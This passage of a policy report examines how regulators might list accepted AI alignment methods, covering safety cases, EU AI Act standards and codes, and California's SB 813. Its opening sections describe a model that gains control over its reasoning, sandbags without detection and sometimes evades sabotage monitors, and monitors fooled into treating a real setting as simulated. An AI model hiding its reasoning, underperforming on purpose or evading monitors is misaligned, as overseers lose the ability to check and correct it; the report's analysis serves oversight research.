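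OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted by The Stack, describes this as "a substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

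These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so by OpenAI's account the model became both better behaved and harder to check.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This difference is hard to assess on its own because the number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of the misbehaviour a monitor notices. If the detection rate had dropped from 90% to 45%, the flags would have halved even if both models misbehaved equally often. Nothing published suggests that detection fell that far, but a reviewer would want a separate estimate of the detection rate,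 for example from planting known misbehaviour in the records and counting how much the monitor finds.

Changes in design could make reasoning even less readable. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in words. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a listed alignment method that relies on readable reasoning would at least need a minimum level of monitorability, below which the listing no longer applies.

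### Ten failures with measurable fixes

Some alignment failures do show up reliably in tests, and the evidence on these is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues studied ten, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

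share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to work on every benchmark to score well. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods reduced the failures in almost all the simulated conversations run with Petri, an auditing tool. They still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. That last result is the kind of evidence a list of accepted methods needs, because the researchers reused a written recipe to train a new model.

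Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck has inflated it somewhat. Even if the 85% figure were accurate, a good deal of deception would remain, since a model that started with a score of 40% would reach only 91%.

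All ten selected methods also reduced the models' ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops passed the study's safety check, which could reliably detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. A regulator would need larger samples before promising developers that a listed method was harmless.

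In an early experiment on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, close to the released version's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose the data, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on small models, where Petri was an independent check.

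The study answers part of the objection about transfer by showing that varied benchmarks can reduce training to the test. It provides much less evidence about scheming, because Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A regulator could reasonably consider provisionally listing a method for reducing sycophancy in a named family of models, but would need a way to measure concealed disloyalty before listing a method for preventing it.

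### Listing tests and processes

A regulator could also leave training methods off the list and vet the ways in which developers test and supervise their models. OpenAI has argued that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Developers already use or recommend several procedures that an entry could describe:

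- **Alignment tests.** The developer uses several kinds of secret scenario, reports every run, and states how often the model recognised a test.
- **Protected reasoning.** Automated graders cannot see reasoning traces during training, and access logs prove it.
- **Permanent records.** The developer keeps transcripts of what its agents did in storage that nobody can alter.
- **Live monitoring.** OpenAI's system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.
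- **An internal gate.** A model must pass an alignment evaluation before more employees can use it, a rule that OpenAI introduced for Astra.

An auditor could check most of these entries from documents and logs, and they depend less on how a particular model works. But a developer could follow all five and still have a dangerous model. Like the testing conditions in the previous section, they should satisfy only a duty to test or monitor.

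If a regulator lists a training method, it can limit the entry to models below a stated level of capability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), in November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that would rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would be based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

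Perplexity would be a poor limit on its own, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and these could behave very differently despite sharing that base. Perplexity is still easy to measure and hard to dispute. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations, and it should be used the same way in a list entry.

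### A listed method inside a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

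A list entry covers a method that many developers can use, whereas a safety case covers one system. This makes safety cases better suited to alignment, since the developer has to make a new argument for each model rather than assume that earlier results carry over. But they are slower and more expensive to review. The developer writes the argument and knows far more about the model than the reviewer does, so a persuasive case may still be wrong. Safety cases also lack the certainty that a list is meant to provide, because a developer cannot know in advance whether the regulator will accept its case.

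On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and include written dissents and approval by senior leaders. Mowshowitz thought they would be a large improvement if fully implemented, but doubted that they would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

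By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and arranged for four outside organisations to assess parts of its work. Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions. Mowshowitz quotes these claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and argues there that assessors get less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised. The table pairs each claim with a hypothetical entry in a list of accepted methods.

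| Claim | Possible list entry | What the developer must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | A procedure for reviewing training tasks and graders | Staff corrected the faults they found in this model's training |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | An alignment test procedure | The tests were hard enough for this model |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Permanent records and live monitoring | Staff searched the records and explained the alarms |
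| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A test that plants known misbehaviour for monitors to find | Monitors would also catch kinds that nobody planted |

A training method could support one more step in a safety case. Suppose the regulator had listed deliberative alignment for models up to a certain capability. The developer could cite the entry as evidence that this training reduces covert actions in such models, then show that its own model is within the range and that the training produced similar results. Nuclear plant operators cite the NRC's topical reports similarly. The presumption would cover only that step, and the regulator could still reject the safety case as a whole.

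The reviewer would also have to consider how the steps fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has left a model with a tendency toward subversion, and a 10% chance that monitors would miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of undetected subversion is 1%. But when Anthropic tested new monitors, which read reasoning traces, on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's biased reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Where one fault can defeat both safeguards, the combined risk could be close to 10%. A regulator that vets a training method and a monitor separately, as separate entries on a list, would not see this risk.

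## How does the EU AI Act use standards and codes as routes to compliance?

The EU AI Act sets requirements but seldom names the safety method a developer must use. Developers can show that they have met the requirements in four ways: harmonised standards, common specifications, codes of practice, and "alternative adequate means", the Act's phrase for everything else. These differ in who writes the document and who has to prove what when an authority doubts compliance.

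A company's routes to compliance depend on what it makes. The Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. It separately regulates general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. High-risk systems got their first harmonised standard in October 2026. Frontier developers have a code of practice, which gives them less legal protection than a harmonised standard would.

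### Four routes and their legal force

Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform only to the requirements that the standard covers, and only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators writing "essential requirements" and standards bodies supplying the technical detail. An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that a system breaks the law. Under Article 82, a national authority can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The presumption applies only to the Act, so it does not bar a claim for compensation.

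Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. Following a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited harmonised standard. However, a company that does not follow a harmonised standard only has to meet the legal requirement, while one that does not follow a common specification must justify its own solution as "at least equivalent". Common specifications therefore set a minimum level of protection even for companies that do not use them.

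Codes of practice have a weaker effect than harmonised standards. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate them. Article 55 lets developers of the most capable models rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only a standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

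| Route | Author | Effect of following it | What a company that departs from it must show | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once cited | That it meets the legal requirement | One cited, for high-risk systems |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | That its solution is at least equivalent | No plans announced as of February |
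| Code of practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Alternative adequate means | In use for general-purpose models |
| Alternative adequate means | The developer | None in advance | Not applicable | Open to developers of general-purpose models |

If a cited standard contained the hypothetical biological-weapons filter and a developer ran it exactly as written, an official who thought the filter too weak would need evidence that it did not meet the Act's requirement. If the filter appeared only in a code, the official could ask the developer to explain why it was enough for this model, and an inconclusive answer would probably count against the developer.

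For some high-risk systems, following a standard also saves a company the cost of an outside assessment. Under Article 43, a company that makes a biometric system may check its own compliance if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use an independent assessor. But a manufacturer cannot take its product out of the high-risk category by following standards and checking the product itself. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, some manufacturers had hoped to do this, but the Commission rejected the argument in May 2026.

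### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and corrects its products. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. The standard applies to any sector and covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, write the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

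The Commission first asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, according to the opening letter in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one based on the Act's final text. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, published on 14 October.

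A company that implements the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. However, in its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the Article 40 presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which would leave out Article 17. A court might have to settle the point if an authority challenged a company that had followed the standard.

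Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the AI system itself:

- risk management (Article 9)
- the quality of training and test data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic logs (Article 12)
- information for the organisations that use the system (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

EN 18286 gives no presumption for any of these, although a quality system has to include procedures for many of them. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard addresses human oversight and data quality. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, might have a quality system that requires staff to test each version for bias, record the results and approve the release. If the company follows EN 18286, an authority should presume that this quality system is adequate,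 but the authority can still find that the software discriminates because the company trained it on poor data.

The European Commission had already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a match for Article 17, although companies that follow the standard might have hoped to use it to comply. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. Similar procedures, such as audits and risk registers, can therefore protect different things.

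According to the same reply, Commission officials review drafts using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for demonstrating compliance objectively. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

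One item on the checklist fits EN 18286 badly. Under that item, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but a quality management standard mostly covers how a company works. The criteria also focus on whether the text is clear, testable and faithful to the law. This check is useful but falls well short of the validation that toxicologists expect, because it does not require a trial of whether companies that follow the standard make safer systems.

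If the standard proves inadequate, only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Forty-one months and a postponed deadline

The Commission cited EN 18286 almost 41 months (1,241 days) after its first request. The standards bodies took about 38 months to approve the text, and the Commission took another three to cite it. The 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the standard missed by more than 14 months.

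By October 2025 the delay was serious enough for the two bodies' technical boards to adopt what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that work had accelerated significantly since December.

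This was still too late for the Act's original timetable. Duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, would have begun on 2 August 2026, 73 days before the first citation. Legislators avoided that gap with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for stand-alone uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

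Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the late standards, and national governments' slowness in setting up their authorities and assessment systems, among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The standards were voluntary, so companies could lawfully have complied without them. In practice, though, legislators treated the list of standards as something companies needed before the requirements could apply, so the people the requirements were meant to protect have to wait longer.

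Companies now have nearly 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the December 2027 deadline. They may have much less time with the other standards. EN 18286 went out for public comment at the end of October 2025 and was cited in the Official Journal almost a year later. The draft risk-management standard went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). At the same pace, the Commission would cite it in about April or May 2027, leaving companies roughly seven months to adapt.

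EN 18286 was developed quickly for a European standard. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would cut the average time for developing a standard from around six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Four years is still longer than the time between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the proposal.

Two other parts of the proposal may matter more for AI. *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, reports that companies could use intermediate results to support compliance while the full standard is still being prepared. The Commission could also make wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, subject to conditions and safeguards. Using intermediate results resembles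 provisionally listing a method and would carry the same risk. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any part of the proposal.

### The safety and security chapter for frontier models

A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model could use EN 18286 for the tool, but the standard does not help the model's developer show that the model is safe. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's 2025 request for standards covers only high-risk systems. Frontier developers therefore rely on the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which the Commission and the AI Board found adequate in August 2025.

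The code of practice's safety and security chapter is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, companies that provide these models must test them, including by simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks.

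The chapter turns these duties into ten commitments. In outline, the developer writes a framework that explains how it will identify risks and how much risk it will accept. It then tests each model against the framework, adds safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. It can do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer chooses many of the methods and thresholds itself, so even a signatory that follows every step may have to defend those choices as good enough.

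Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Companies may lawfully refuse to sign the code, and the Commission cannot fine them for refusing. Those that refuse mostly face the same extra work and closer scrutiny as companies outside the content-marking code. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission warned that this could include more requests for access to non-signatories' models. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. This makes the code partly a reduced-penalty safe harbour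 for signatories, though the Act does not specify the size of the reduction.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

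As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal order under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Act does not oblige the Commission to publish its requests for information, so the lack of announced penalties is weak evidence of how strict it has been. But without such a decision, nobody has yet seen how much weight the Commission gives the code in a contested case.

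A signatory's duties can also grow without any change in the code's text. The code repeatedly calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A developer that tests its model in 2026 with the techniques that satisfied the code in 2025 may therefore fall short if researchers have since found a much better way to bring out dangerous capabilities.

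This means the AI Office doesn't have to rewrite the code whenever someone improves a safeguard, whereas a standard takes years to revise. But it also leaves developers less certain that they comply. A company that follows EN 18286 can compare its procedures with a fixed text, while a frontier developer has to judge which new results are reliable enough to count as the state of the art, and the AI Office may disagree. This is probably a reasonable trade-off for methods that change as fast as filters do, especially since the code gives no presumption of conformity that would protect developers using outdated methods.

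### Who writes the standards

Because a cited standard has legal effects, the people who write it have some of the power of legislators. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, objects that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

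The share of industry representatives on the committee is disputed. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

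Both figures could be accurate, because they come from different counts and the result depends heavily on how consultants are classified. An independent expert may have corporate clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person, so it cannot resolve this. A simple count would also miss differences in influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, which few charities can afford.

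The Commission defended industry's central role by arguing that standards need people with technical expertise and that private companies are the main users of standards. Both points are fair, but the companies that know the most about the methods also gain the most if a standard accepts an easy one. NIST had a similar problem when it relied on the NSA's advice about random-number generators.

Groups representing smaller companies and consumers also have some influence in the committee. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that developed the quality-management standard, EN 18286. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group and says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU funds some of this participation through grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation. These grants have to cover all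 of each organisation's work on standards, not only AI.

Outsiders find it hard to check who influenced a draft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work, and its code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part or whom they work for. CEN-CENELEC responded to the inquiry by summarising its transparency practices, and the Commission credited JTC 21 with additional efforts to inform the public. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have settled much of the text.

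Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice complicate this secrecy. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and noted that the Commission closely monitors how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

The Commission accepts both rulings but reads the second narrowly. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so in the Commission's view drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. It adds that publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This narrow reading is plausible, but it lets the public see the text only after the important decisions have been made. The Commission can follow the arguments through seven officials registered as observers in the committee,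 but its claim to monitor the process closely is hard to reconcile with its statement that it has no documents showing whom the experts work for.

Even the finished text of a standard can cost money. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), offers it as a PDF for purchase. The standard has been part of EU law, on the Commission's own reasoning, since the Commission cited it in October, and the Commission has a duty to disclose it. The proposed Standardisation Regulation would go further by making about 3,650 harmonised standards free to read online, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report. Sales help fund the standards bodies, so they may need other funding if access becomes free.

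The code for frontier developers was drafted more openly, although it has less legal force. The independent experts who wrote it published several drafts and took comments from roughly a thousand participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. But anyone could compare the drafts and see which commitments had become weaker.

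In May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission about a meeting between its officials and her inquiry team (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency in the organisations that develop the AI standards, though she cannot force it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's February reply remains its fullest public defence of the current system, and neither the Commission nor CEN-CENELEC appears to have publicly answered the new request by early December. Most of the standards for high-risk AI are still unfinished, so a change in the rules on affiliations or drafts could affect how experts write them.

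## What have US lawmakers done with safe harbours for AI developers?

As of early December 2026, no American law appeared to shield frontier developers from private lawsuits in return for following approved safety practices. In March 2025, California considered a bill, SB 813, that would have given the makers of certified AI models a nearly complete defence to claims for injury and property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026, which has the state approve assessors and allows courts to treat an audit as evidence. Other lawmakers have proposed or enacted protection for companies that follow a risk-management framework, obey an equivalent federal rule or publish certain documents.

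### Dean Ball's private regulators

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private organisations should set and enforce safety standards for frontier developers. The system would be voluntary and would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
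2. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which publishes standards, certifies the developer if it meets them, and audits it once a year.
3. The certified developer becomes immune from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation over wrongful injury) when someone else misuses its model and causes harm.
4. The private body can end a developer's protection for breaking the standards, and the commission can revoke the licence of a body that has been negligent.

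Suppose a certified developer uses the hypothetical biological-weapons filter, and an attacker gets past it and injures people. Under Ball's proposal, the victims could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness, but they could still sue for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. Nor would it affect civil rights and consumer protection laws. Within these limits, the protection is conclusive, which is the strongest effect on the scale.

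Ball thinks courts are badly suited to policing misuse of a general-purpose technology. He compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers are largely protected from claims over what customers do with them. Almost any misuse of a system with human-level intelligence is arguably foreseeable, so he sees no clear limit to a developer's liability. He notes that victims receive only about half the money that American tort cases award, and that claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.

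The comparison with telephones is limited because a phone company carries words that a caller chose, while an AI model composes the answer itself and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas a developer could stay out of his system altogether.

The commission would judge whether a private body was technically competent, and would leave it largely free to choose its own standards and tests. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. But there are so few frontier developers that one revocation could remove protection from most of them, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might be reluctant to revoke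 a licence.

Ball also suggested two weaker versions. One would give full immunity only up to a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, and either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection above it. The other would replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for all tort claims. He expected that some developers would not join if the presumption were all they received.

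### The certification defence in SB 813

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, when he published his paper. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that he replaced the entire text on 26 March with a plan for certifying AI.

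The March version let California's Attorney General designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it.

A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage had an affirmative defence if one of these organisations had certified the model at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The defendant had to prove only that certification, so the defence was close to conclusive compliance.

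The March bill's defence was also broader than Ball's immunity. It covered any injury or property damage that a certified model caused, whereas Ball would protect developers only against claims over other people's misuse. The bill excluded only intentional misconduct, while Ball would exclude gross negligence and recklessness. The wording did not limit the defence to developers, so a hospital that used a certified model carelessly might have tried to rely on it. The drafting was also inconsistent, since the organisations had to certify developers but the defence applied to certified models.

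### How the legal effect changed

McNerney and the legislature amended the bill repeatedly over the next 17 months. These five versions show the main changes.

| Version | Who approves the assessors | Who sets the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Each assessor | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Each assessor, subject to minimum requirements for its plan | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
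| 5 January 2026 | A new state commission | Each assessor | None stated |
| 2 July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | The commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Outside bodies, whose standards the agency identifies | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025, on condition of amendments that replaced the defence with a presumption. The claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". California law recognises one kind of presumption that makes the other side prove its case and a weaker kind that disappears once the other side offers enough contrary evidence. The bill did not specify which kind applied, but its wording resembles the weaker kind.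 In a negligence case the claimant has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so a presumption that disappeared at that point would have helped the developer very little.

The presumption also covered fewer claims. American law sometimes holds the maker of a defective product liable no matter how careful it was. A certificate would have defeated such a claim under the March version, but a presumption of reasonable care would not, because the claim does not depend on whether the maker took care.

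In January 2026 McNerney deleted the liability clause. He renamed the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs) and gave a new state commission the job of designating them. An IVO's plan had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurements and set targets for them. The state would therefore have looked at an applicant's methods, but each IVO would still have decided what a safe model was.

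The drafts from June and July 2026 came closest to a public list. The commission itself would have published two tiers of standards, one for meeting the minimum that state law required and one for substantially exceeding it. Each entry would have named the relevant law, the type of AI system it covered, and when it was adopted and last revised. Independent experts could have submitted standards for the higher tier, and the commission could have tested its standards in voluntary pilot programmes. These features resemble the application procedures on other regulators' lists and the limits those lists set on where each entry applies, but the commission's entries would have been criteria for assessing a system rather than specific safeguards such as a filter.

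On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both tiers. Six days later the final text passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0.

### Why the protection and the published standards disappeared

Official analyses of the bill give some of the reasons but do not fully explain the legislators' motives. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, after the presumption had replaced the defence. According to the committee's cost estimate, the presumption might encourage people to bring claims and make trials more complicated, at about $10,500 per day in court. However, a presumption in favour of the defendant would more likely discourage claims. Longer trials are a more plausible worry, since the two sides might have to argue about whether a certificate was valid as well as whether the developer was careful. The committee approved the bill in January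 2026, after the liability clause had been removed, although its cost estimate still described the deleted presumption.

Removing the protection did not win over the bill's opponents. The January analysis in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, as opponents, along with business groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". This was a reasonable complaint, because a developer would now have had to pay for verification without any stated benefit in court.

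The published standards were probably too expensive. In August 2026 the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that the commission would have ongoing costs of "tens of millions of dollars". It would have had to hire AI experts to turn working groups' advice into standards, take those standards through formal rulemaking, and keep them current. The agency responsible for this work had existed only since 1 July. California's technology department also feared that the commission would duplicate work under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every affected industry.

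McNerney's amendments removed most of these costs by relying on standards that others have written, but this means California will not do the vetting that a list of accepted methods requires.

California legislators had tried several times to require independent audits of AI, but none of those requirements had become law by August 2026. Business groups objected that nobody had established who was qualified to do the audits or how to hold careless auditors to account. There was still a reason to pass what remained of SB 813, because it begins to answer that objection by setting up a way to approve assessors before any law requires developers to use one.

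### SB 813 as signed

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. There may therefore be no designated IVOs in the law's first year, and the law does not require anyone to hire one.

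An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, measurements and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, it sends the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The agency must consider lapses such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend an IVO.

IVOs may charge the developers they assess at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A draft from 24 August had defined an IVO as financially independent of the company it assessed, and McNerney relaxed this two days later. The ban on contingent fees removes the most direct incentive for bias, but an assessor could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again, a pressure that private building certifiers also faced in New Zealand and England.

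The clause on lawsuits applies when someone blames an AI system for an injury or loss. An auditor's use of one of the standards that the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is the lowest step on the scale. A court could probably have considered a good audit without the clause, so the clause mainly saves developers from having to argue that the audit is relevant. It does not require the audit to have had a favourable result, so a claimant could also use an audit that found the developer's safeguards weak.

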